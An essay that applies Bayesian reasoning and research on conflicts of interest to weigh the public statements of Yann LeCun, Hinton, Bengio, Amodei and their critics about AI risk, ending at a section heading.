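Suppose the risk from AI is either low or high. An independent expert says "the risk is low" with probability 0.9 if it is low and 0.3 if it is high. The ratio of these probabilities, 3, is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly his statement supports a low risk. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, a listener multiplies her odds that the risk is low by this ratio. If she started with even odds, her odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

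We can now assume that the expert has a stake in people believing the risk is low. Half the time, the stake makes him say "low" regardless of what he would otherwise have concluded, and the rest of the time he speaks as before.

- If the risk is low, he says so with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
- If the risk is high, he still says it is low with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

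The ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.65, or about 1.5, and the listener ends up 59% confident instead of 75%. Three such experts would be about as informative as one independent expert if their biases were unrelated, which wouldn't be true of colleagues at one company. An expert who repeats a claim also adds little evidence, since he probably repeats it for the same reason he first made it.

Suppose instead that the stake pushes him the other way, so that half the time he denies that the risk is low, whatever he believes. He then says "low" with probability 0.45 if it is low and 0.15 if it is high, so the ratio is still 3. The stake makes the statement rarer but no less reliable. LeCun's job at Meta is therefore no reason to trust his criticism of LLMs less, and the same is true of Hinton's talk of extinction while Google employed him. But the ratio doesn't rise above 3 either, so a statement against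 interest is stronger evidence than an independent expert's only if people wait until they are unusually sure before making one.

The same calculation applies to an expert who warns of the risk. Suppose an independent expert calls the risk high with probability 0.9 if it is high and 0.3 if it is low. If a research grant or a law he wants leads him to call it high half the time whatever the actual risk, those probabilities again become 0.95 and 0.65, and the ratio between them also falls from 3 to about 1.5. Bengio's warnings have needed a similar discount since he launched LawZero.

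The "half the time" in these examples is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure for any of the three men. The result depends heavily on it:

| How often the stake decides what the expert says | Likelihood ratio | Listener's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.0 | 75% |
| 10% of the time | 2.5 | 71% |
| 25% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 54% |
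| Always | 1.0 | 50% |

Two people can therefore agree about every one of LeCun's investments and still disagree about how far to trust him.

The starting ratio of 3 is also an assumption, and it may be too high. If experts can barely tell a dangerous future from a safe one, an independent expert might call the risk low with probability 0.6 when it is low and 0.5 when it is high. The ratio would then be only 1.2, so there would be little trust for a stake to reduce.

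### What sponsorship does in medicine

The best measurements of this kind of bias come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on whether drug and device studies had different outcomes when the manufacturer sponsored them. Sponsored studies reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product 1.34 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51), and reported favourable results on whether the product worked 1.27 times as often.

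The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when researchers interpret their data, which is the part of a study most like giving an opinion.

Cochrane's figure happens to fit the worked example closely. If low and high risk are equally likely, the independent expert says "low" 60% of the time and the expert with a stake says it 80%, or 1.33 times as often. So "half the time" is a reasonable guess if a stake sways opinions about AI as much as sponsorship sways the conclusions of drug studies. The ends of Cochrane's interval would give likelihood ratios of about 1.9 and 1.2.

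There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is the same size. The reviewers rated the evidence on conclusions as low quality. Companies may also prefer to fund trials they expect to succeed, which would raise the figure even if every author were impartial. This could help explain why, in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor 92% of the time, against 80% for trials with mixed funding. On the other hand, a stake might sway a forecast about extinction more than a drug trial, because a trial produces data that limit what its authors can say and a forecast does not.

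A later review, Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (2020), is closer to the case of an expert giving an opinion. Opinion pieces by authors with financial conflicts recommended the drug or device 2.62 times as often as other pieces, but the confidence interval of 0.91 to 7.55 is consistent with either a very large effect or none. When the reviewers added guidelines, committee reports and narrative reviews, the ratio was 1.26, with an interval of 1.09 to 1.44. Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as the drug they discussed.

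That review found only one study of stakes other than money. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors recommended routine breast cancer screening about twice as often as guidelines without them. A radiologist's attachment to screening resembles Bengio's attachment to safety research or LeCun's to world models. But the study covered just 12 guidelines and its result was statistically uncertain, so it doesn't show how much less to trust an expert with such a stake.

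The closest medical parallel may be the public dispute among experts over whether rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused heart attacks. Authors who recommended the drug were 4.3 times as likely to have financial conflicts as those who opposed it, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The figure doesn't establish whether the money or the opinion came first. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, which covers rosiglitazone and a similar drug, reports that trials came out less favourable to the drug being tested when a competitor sponsored them. This is relevant to LeCun's criticism of LLMs because he now runs a rival to the companies that build them.

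### Why knowing about a stake may not be enough

LeCun's jobs are public knowledge, so listeners could allow for them when judging what he says. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether people do this when they learn of an adviser's conflict of interest.

In one experiment, 147 students valued jars of coins that held $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a figure. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and wrote down a guess. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators whose advisers earned more from high guesses read a note in large bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

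| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no warning | Adviser paid for high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Estimators who had read the warning moved further from the advice, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their advisers had inflated the advice by another four dollars, and the guesses became less accurate. The researchers suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and felt less guilty because the estimator had been warned.

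The jars were a flawed test because most people undervalued them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem. It had 261 participants and used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who were paid for high guesses went $31,351 above their private estimates when they could hide their incentive, and $51,562 above when they had to disclose it. This time, the warned estimators discounted the advice significantly more, but not enough, and they earned over a third less per house than those who weren't warned.

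These participants were strangers playing for a few dollars, whereas LeCun has a reputation to protect, and it is mostly his critics who bring up his stake. Cain doesn't conclude that disclosure usually backfires, and expects it to help experienced people who know how much to discount what they hear. But the temptation to exaggerate probably exists outside the laboratory too. Speakers who expect listeners to discount their claims have a reason to use stronger words, so it would be unwise to read much into whether someone with a stake calls a danger "unlikely" or "preposterous".

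Cain and Moore also asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some of the students that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no measurable difference. Similarly, a reader may decide to disregard Hinton's 10% to 20% and still settle on an estimate close to it. LeCun's near-zero could have the same effect in the other direction.

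### Company money in technology research

Research on technology companies is newer than the medical research, and so far it has mostly measured ties and topics rather than conclusions. For *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, and found such ties in 49% of the papers. Only 20% of the papers gave any sign of one.

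Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work. That pattern would suit a company that prefers to blame its users. But the researchers who found it can't tell whether the ties changed what scientists chose to study or whether companies chose scientists who already studied topics that suited them.

Bak-Coleman and O'Connor (2025) call the second possibility "industrial selection". It resembles the way calm researchers end up in AI companies, except that the company chooses whom to fund. In their example, drug companies supported heart researchers whose methods tended to make anti-arrhythmic drugs look safe and effective. Many of those researchers became prominent partly because of that funding.

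Something similar could happen in AI, where papers funded by the largest companies attract more citations, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025). Citations measure attention, though, and a much-cited paper isn't necessarily biased. None of this work gives a number for the likelihood-ratio example, but it does suggest that a company may have more effect on which experts the public hears from than on what any one of them says.

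The most direct evidence on AI risk comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents in companies and universities gave the same median estimate, 5%, of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Those in companies were only slightly more hopeful about the overall outcome. If company pay strongly influenced people's beliefs, the median extinction estimate among company respondents should have been lower.

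But many people might pick 5% because it is a round number, which could hide a modest difference. Many academics also have company money. And an ordinary engineer risks nothing by answering a survey, whereas LeCun speaks in public as the face of a company. The survey is a reason to start with a smaller discount for what industry researchers believe, but it doesn't settle how far a stake affects what a chief scientist says.

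Some disagreement may come from what experts have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least worried about catastrophe. But the worry may come first, since people read more about what frightens them. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain LeCun's position well, because he has been answering the main arguments for a decade.

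### Checking LeCun's predictions instead

When an expert has made dated predictions, a listener can check them instead of guessing at motives. LeCun has made several about LLMs. The best known is from January 2022, when he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He said a system trained only on text would therefore never learn this, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, LLMs were answering such questions correctly.

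By late 2026, LLM-based systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and completing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The table compares LeCun's predictions with what had happened by then.

| Date | LeCun's claim | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | A system trained only on text will never learn that an object moves with the table | Wrong |
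| Early 2024 | LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan" | Wrong for mathematics and software |
| Early 2024 | The longer an LLM's answer, the more certain it is to go astray | Wrong in practice, because models correct themselves |
| September 2024 | Supporters of SB 1047 overrate what AI will soon do | Vague, but looking poor after the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 2025 | LLMs are not enough to reach human-level AI | Open |
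| July 2025 | It will take at least five years even to be on a good path to human-level AI | Open until July 2030 |

LeCun also deserves some credit. The biggest improvements since 2024 came after developers added a second kind of training to text prediction, in which models learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. This fits his view that text prediction alone wouldn't be enough.

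In the July 2025 talk on Digital Watch, LeCun said that an LLM uses a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it can't think longer about a hard question. Models were already getting around this limit by writing out long chains of reasoning before answering. LeCun replied in effect that human thinking mostly happens in the head rather than on paper, "unless you do mathematics, which is a special case, or perhaps coding". He treated the same two fields as exceptions in Seoul fifteen months later, so he didn't invent the exceptions after the fact.

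LeCun was less helpful about what would prove him wrong. Asked whether LLMs would ever reach human intelligence, he said something would, but "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". He said this before AMI existed, so the company can't be the reason he now limits his claim to a "pure LLM". But that limit makes the claim very hard to test, because if a descendant of today's systems matches people at everything, he can say it is no longer an LLM.

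LeCun made the failed predictions while he was at Meta, where they went against his own interests. Anyone who considered only that stake would have trusted them fully and been misled. His record is therefore a better reason than his shares in AMI to be careful with his next prediction about LLMs.

He wasn't the only expert to underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. Both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

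### Why a failed forecast doesn't settle the risk

The risk of an AI catastrophe is the probability that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, multiplied by the probability that, if it does, people fail to keep it safe. LeCun's mistakes about LLMs are evidence that powerful AI will arrive sooner than he thought, but they have little bearing on whether people will keep it safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate is 2% if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. So someone who stops believing LeCun about capabilities might reasonably raise their estimate fivefold and still think a catastrophe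 on that scale probably won't happen.

LeCun expects human-level AI, possibly within a decade, so he can't base his case on its being impossible. When he compared AI to jet aircraft in the July 2025 talk, as he later did in Seoul, his interviewer, Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic*, objected that governments regulate aviation heavily and AI hardly at all. Though calm about the risks, LeCun also admitted that designing goals and guardrails that keep an AI from doing dangerous things was "not a solved problem". Testing LLMs' abilities won't show whether engineers can solve it in time.

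Short-term forecasts also don't show which side to trust about the long term. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record of accurate predictions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither group changed its views much after four months of argument. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had known answers, and the two groups had done equally well on them overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

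In a smaller project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to look together for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Again, neither side changed its view much. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, whose reputation rests on being accurate and who had no obvious commercial reason to play down the danger. Their view is close to LeCun's, so a reader who gives his word no weight still has to account for theirs.

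## LeCun's own charges about other people's motives

LeCun also discounts people's views when they have a stake in the dispute, so readers can judge him by the same standard. Since 2023 he has argued that leading AI companies play up the danger of AI to get their competitors regulated, and he has named people he accuses of this.

### The exchange of October 2023

In October 2023, as the British government prepared to host an international summit on AI safety, LeCun told the Financial Times that rival companies wanted "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He attributed this to a "superiority complex", the belief that only they could develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Gizmodo's *Meta's AI guy* treated the interview as an attempt, on Meta's behalf, to talk regulators out of new laws.

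On Sunday 29 October Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, challenged LeCun on X, in posts reproduced by DailyAI. He asked for "arguments rather than acronyms" and said that nobody could refute the case for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Tegmark was the first to mention lobbying in this exchange, and he presumably meant Meta's.

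LeCun answered that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. He then told Tegmark that Tegmark himself, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition to those who are lobbying for a ban" on open AI research. If their "fearmongering campaigns" succeeded, he said, a few companies would end up controlling AI.

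LeCun thus accused the three executives of self-interest and the academics of helping them, which a person can do without gaining anything or even noticing. News reports soon blurred the two charges. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* describes the executives as supplying the ammunition. Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) says he accused AI founders of fearmongering, although he addressed those words to Tegmark.

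LeCun made the distinction explicit in his 31 October reply to Hinton, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses by banning open research and open models. About a month later he called AI doomers the "useful idiots" of the proprietary AI industry, according to a collection of his posts on Hugging Face. That phrase is ruder, but it also implies that they were helping the industry unknowingly.

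According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, LeCun objected in the same long reply to Tegmark that calls to regulate AI research imply that the people doing it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil, even though he accused three of those people in that reply of trying to capture their industry.

### How Hassabis, Hinton and Bengio replied

Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had said and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture. He listed three concerns: immediate harms such as misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of controlling AI that matches people at everything. He wanted governments to start discussing the last one early, rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

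A denial from an accused executive proves little, especially since DeepMind was then advising the British government on AI. Hassabis also said that misuse raised a question about "access to these systems". Open weights give everyone access, so he evidently had concerns about the kind of release LeCun was defending. We can't tell from his answer whether safety or business motivated those concerns.

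Hinton was replying mainly to Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, who had made a similar accusation. Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were creating fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and said it didn't fit the fact that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat.

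That is a good answer to anyone who thinks big companies invented the idea of extinction from AI, but not to LeCun, who never said that Hinton profited from his warnings. Still, LeCun's charge is a poor reason to doubt Hinton. A chemist who finds lead in a town's tap water helps the firms that sell bottled water, but the lead is still there. If Hinton is right about the danger, it doesn't matter much that Altman may find his warnings useful.

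Bengio told Business Insider on 2 November that LeCun was claiming there was no problem when "he doesn't know — nobody knows". Bengio thought it dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. He pointed out that LeCun himself accepted that AI might reach human level within a few years to a few decades.

Bengio also agreed with part of LeCun's case. He said that governments writing rules for AI should listen to independent voices and not only to technology companies. He ranked the concentration of power, which LeCun would put first, as "the number two problem" after existential risk. Bengio's concern that companies might use AI to gain too much power makes him an unlikely ally of a corporate lobby, even an inadvertent one, though his warnings could still be useful to it.

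### Whether the companies behaved as he said

LeCun had some grounds for suspicion in 2023. That May, Altman proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a government agency license the most powerful AI models. Licences can keep newcomers out of an industry, whatever their purpose.

California's SB 1047 was a test of LeCun's charge the following year. The bill would have had the effect he had warned about, bearing hardest on open models, so companies that wanted to shut those models out had reason to welcome it. Of the three companies he had accused, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic eventually gave it qualified support. LeCun could reply that the bill would have burdened these companies too, and that they may have preferred national rules they could help write, but the opposition from Google and OpenAI still counts against his charge.

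The charge fits Google and OpenAI even less well now. In July 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading AI lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Google and OpenAI have therefore publicly taken LeCun's side on the policy he accused them of trying to defeat, although signing a letter commits them to little and both still depend on selling access to closed models. They may also have changed their minds since 2023.

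LeCun weakened the charge himself in a post from about the same weeks, also in the Hugging Face collection: "I know that Demis, at least, is sincere in his claims". The concession deserves some weight because it didn't help his case and he has known Hassabis for years. But it is hard to reconcile with his post of 31 October, in which he said that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". He was implying that other big technology companies were lying, and Hassabis runs AI at one of the biggest.

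### From three executives to one

LeCun's attacks have since concentrated on Amodei. In 2025, when LeCun was still at Meta, a Threads user asked him whether Amodei was a doomer or a hype merchant. LeCun answered that Amodei was a doomer who nevertheless kept working on human-level AI, which could only mean that Amodei was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and thought only he was enlightened enough to have such a tool. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* quotes the exchange.

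Another possible explanation is that Amodei believes others will build dangerous AI whether or not he does, and that it is better for cautious people to be among the leaders. This reasoning could be wrong, and it is convenient for someone who runs an AI company. But it is neither dishonest nor especially conceited, and a fair list of his possible motives would have to include it.

At VivaTech in 2026, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", the French Tech Journal reports. He compared them to the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire resisting the printing press.

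In the October 2026 Fortune interview, LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety have "an agenda to push", and explained that he meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and careful reasoning, how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its members give high priority to reducing existential risk. LeCun called the movement "super toxic" and said its followers inside AI labs suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions.

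As evidence, he cited Amodei's family tie to Open Philanthropy, a foundation aligned with effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving. Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. LeCun said that Amodei "tries to distance himself" from the foundation "but he's totally into it". Amodei denies being an effective altruist, though he and several other Anthropic founders have attended the movement's events. The company says its staff hold a range of views.

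Having a brother-in-law in the movement shows that Amodei has heard its arguments, which nobody disputes, but it is weak evidence of what he thinks. LeCun could have made a better case by pointing to funding, because Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of AI safety research. Researchers who depend on such grants have a stake in the danger being real, much as LeCun has a stake in world models. That would be a reason to give their claims less weight, but not to call them paranoid.

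### The November post about open models

On Sunday 22 November 2026, days after Anthropic went public, LeCun again attributed Amodei's warnings to a commercial motive. He was replying to a posted video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that a developer who releases a model's weights can't monitor its use or take it back. LeCun said that ever since GPT-2 Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal", which would leave Amodei in control. He added that effective altruism "basically owns Anthropic" and called it "a messianic cult". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026), the source of these quotations, reports that Amodei had not publicly responded.

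Amodei had already addressed the substance of this charge in July, when he wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he was rejecting accusations that the company wanted to protect its business from competition. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

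Anthropic does ask for three measures that would affect its competitors. It wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable open and closed models, tighter controls on AI chip exports to China, and action against companies that copy the outputs of other firms' models on an industrial scale to train their own. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models, so the last two measures would slow some of Anthropic's main open competitors.

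The tests would apply to everyone but, like SB 1047, might be harder on open models. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters, but the developer of an open model may have to keep the weights private. Such a law could stop the release of the most capable open models even if nobody had called for a ban. LeCun is right that Anthropic's proposals could have this effect and that Anthropic would gain from it. But he is wrong to describe them as a plan to outlaw open models in general, since most would presumably pass.

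He also offers little evidence of Amodei's purpose, and some facts suggest a different one. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei for asking for too little. Amodei expects extremely powerful AI within a year or two, but to address the risk of losing control of it, he wanted to start with transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and add stricter rules only as evidence accumulated. If he were exaggerating the danger to get competitors banned, he would probably have pushed for strict rules sooner.

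LeCun's own date for the start of the campaign also weakens his charge. OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It didn't start selling access to its models until 2020, and Anthropic didn't exist until 2021. If Amodei was already warning about open releases in 2019, he was doing so when he had hardly any closed-model business to protect. The same kind of evidence counts equally in LeCun's favour, because he called existential risk remote years before Meta had an LLM to give away.

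LeCun could answer that Amodei wanted control rather than money. But he had told Fortune seven weeks earlier that Amodei was "completely deluded". If Amodei is deluded, he believes in the danger and has no need to hype it. Perhaps LeCun thinks Amodei sincerely holds a belief that also suits him, as Bengio's remarks on motivated cognition suggest people can, but the post describes a deliberate strategy.

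### What LeCun said about his own interest

In May 2026, LeCun told people not to listen to chief executives who predict that AI will destroy jobs, because they have "a vested interest", according to Angelo (2026) in *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*. His reasoning obviously applies to executive chairmen too, and he is the executive chairman of AMI Labs.

LeCun didn't hide his job when he made his charge in October 2023. Everyone in the argument knew that he worked for Meta, and news reports gave his title. But in his reply to Tegmark, he said he supported open models because he believed in creativity, democracy, market forces and the regulation of products. He did not add that Meta gained when governments left open models alone. He also warned that AI might be controlled by a few companies in China and on the American West Coast, where Meta has its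 headquarters.

Two days later he did bring up Meta, in the post about the one big company he said wasn't lying. He presented its openness as a mark of honesty and didn't mention a business reason for it. In another post from those weeks, he wrote that the enthusiasm for the first Llama convinced Meta's leaders that the benefits of releasing Llama 2 would far outweigh the risks. This may well be true, but he didn't say whose benefits they had in mind.

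When opponents brought up LeCun's employer, he tended to talk about theirs. When Tegmark remarked on corporate lobbying, LeCun replied that Meta's rivals were the ones doing it. At the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, responded to LeCun's case for open AI. By LeCun's account in the Hugging Face collection, Smith said that Llama wasn't really open because one person controls Meta, whereas a nonprofit owned OpenAI. LeCun called this "very strange" and asked whether Microsoft's own cloud service didn't run on Linux, the open-source operating system. This was a fair criticism of Microsoft, but it didn't address Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta.

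The Decoder defended LeCun better than he defended himself. In its article on the October exchange, it acknowledged Meta's commercial interest in Llama but argued that LeCun could work wherever he liked, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. The case for his sincerity is persuasive, but Meta's interest still matters because a company can benefit from an employee's arguments whether or not he believes them.

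Meta was also lobbying. That November, LeCun signed an open letter asking President Biden not to hinder open-source AI, and he noted that Meta executives had also signed it. He was glad that Nick Clegg, then still at Meta, had defended open models at the British summit. He described the dispute as one between open and closed AI, with Meta and IBM on the same side as the start-ups, rather than one between "Big Tech" and the people. OpenAI and Anthropic were far smaller than Meta at the time.

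Asking for rules that hurt competitors and asking to be left alone can both be forms of regulatory capture. LeCun might say the two are different, and they are, but a company that persuades a government to drop a rule has shaped the law to serve itself as much as one that persuades it to adopt a rule.

LeCun also objected when somebody on his own side was accused. In late 2023 Tegmark alleged corruption over the EU's AI Act. LeCun shared a reply by Cédric O, a former French minister who had become an adviser to the AI company Mistral, and called the accusations "ignominious". Corruption is a graver charge than lobbying, so he wasn't strictly contradicting himself, but a month earlier he had implied that whole companies were lying.

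In 2026 LeCun had less to gain from defending open models than he did at Meta, and his audience knew more about what he did have to gain. At VivaTech he promoted AMI Labs while attacking Anthropic in the same conversation, and Fortune's article covers his plans for the company. Nvidia, which led the letter defending open weights, owns part of AMI. If Amodei's brother-in-law counts against him, then LeCun's ties to Nvidia should count against LeCun, as should his ties to Clegg, who is now a partner at a venture firm that helped lead AMI's first funding round.

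### Why a double standard would not clear the people he accuses

LeCun has therefore applied his test much more strictly to his opponents than to himself. This inconsistency does not make his charge false, just as a smoker can be right that smoking causes cancer. Rejecting the charge for that reason would be another mistake about motives, the *tu quoque* ("you too") fallacy. In 2023 Meta could have been lobbying for its own benefit while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lobbied for theirs, which is probably closer to the truth than either side's account.

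The inconsistency matters only for the parts of the charge that rely on LeCun's word. Anyone can look up what Anthropic asks governments to do and work out who would gain from it, so that part doesn't depend on his credibility. But LeCun can't observe Amodei's purpose, and each time he has described it, he has worked for a company that stood to gain from public doubts about Anthropic.

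## Whether critics of Hinton and Bengio apply the same test to LeCun

LeCun is a party to this dispute, so he unsurprisingly looks harder at his opponents' interests than at his own. Outsiders who share his suspicion of people who warn about AI risk should find it easier to judge both sides fairly.

This section looks at people who have questioned in print the motives of those who warn about AI. It notes whether each accusation concerns Hinton and Bengio or only warners in general, and whether the same critic has said anything about what LeCun gains from Meta or AMI Labs. To count, the critic has to suggest that LeCun's job might affect what he says, or that his company profits from it, not just mention the job. "None found" means that the critic raises no such point in the essay, interview or quoted remarks that contain the accusation, though the critic may have raised it elsewhere.

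The sample has six critics: the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Michael I. Jordan, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, and 80 Level, a news site for people who make video games.

### Andreessen's paid doomers

The harshest accusation is in Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), which borrows an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling illegal liquor. Andreessen thinks the campaign to regulate AI has both groups. In his account, the Baptists sincerely fear catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"), and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source models. The Baptists provide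 the moral case, and the bootleggers get the laws they want. LeCun says something similar about Hinton, Bengio and the big AI companies.

But Andreessen then blurs the two groups. He writes that anyone who gets a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately".

He doesn't name Hinton or Bengio, but he says that some of the true believers helped to invent the technology, and he links to a New York Times report on Hinton leaving Google. The charge about pay wouldn't have fitted either man in June 2023, because Hinton had just given up a salary and Bengio still had the university job he held before he became alarmed.

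Another of Andreessen's suggestions fits Hinton better. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's regrets over the atomic bomb, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A scientist who says his invention might end the world is also saying that it is extremely important, so Hinton could have a reputational stake without noticing it. But Andreessen directs the remark at people who are still building or funding AI, because he thinks their actions contradict their words, and Hinton had stopped.

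At least one piece of Andreessen's evidence about pay is also weak. He links to a Stanford announcement to show that universities pay people to attack AI. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated Andreessen's essay, objects that the researchers already worked at Stanford and that they found many benefits along with some causes for concern. Jacobs himself sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

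Andreessen does not appear to have commented on LeCun's stake. His rule would cover LeCun, because Meta was paying LeCun a salary while he told the public not to worry. But Andreessen was badly placed to point this out, since he has been a director of Meta since June 2008, according to the company's *Management* page. His essay came out a month before Meta released Llama 2, and it called for "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". Directors owe their company loyalty, and listed companies usually pay them partly in shares, so Andreessen and LeCun had an interest in the same company and wanted much the same policy. Andreessen also wrote that he'd had "a front row seat" at the fights over social media content, without mentioning that he sat on Meta's board.

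Andreessen's seat on Meta's board has been public for years. According to TBPN Digest (2025), he disclosed it in an interview that August while praising Meta's glasses. He also told readers at the end of the essay that his firm backs AI engineers, so anyone who read that far knew he stood to gain from AI. Those investments are probably a bigger interest than the board seat. Jacobs commented that Andreessen never asks about his own motives, although he earns more the more AI succeeds.

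Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who mostly agrees with Andreessen about AI, raised the same problem with him in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. Thompson said he usually avoids interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", meaning to promote what they own. Andreessen jokingly accused him of "rank bigotry". But he later said that people who run companies, invest in them or sit on their boards can't say whatever they like, and that he waits until his views are "palatable for the people who rely on me". A stake can therefore affect public debate without anyone lying. Andreessen may believe everything he publishes, but the public doesn't hear the opinions he holds back for his companies' sake.

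Andreessen also gave Thompson an argument against people who warn about AI that doesn't depend on their motives. He said the physicists who invented nuclear weapons were "catastrophically bad at predicting societal impact", so people shouldn't defer to AI's inventors either. That warning is reasonable, but it also applies to LeCun, who is one of AI's inventors and whose reassurance is a prediction about society. Andreessen used it only against "doomers". When Thompson asked whether people could say the same about him, he answered that he was just one voice among many and wasn't the one predicting doom. But in the essay he had predicted that AI might cause the greatest economic boom of all time.

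To his credit, Andreessen wrote that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on the merits. He answered by arguing that AI has no goals of its own because it isn't alive and evolution never trained it to fight for survival. Readers can judge that argument without knowing anything about his investments, and LeCun makes a similar one.

### Ng and Jordan on the companies

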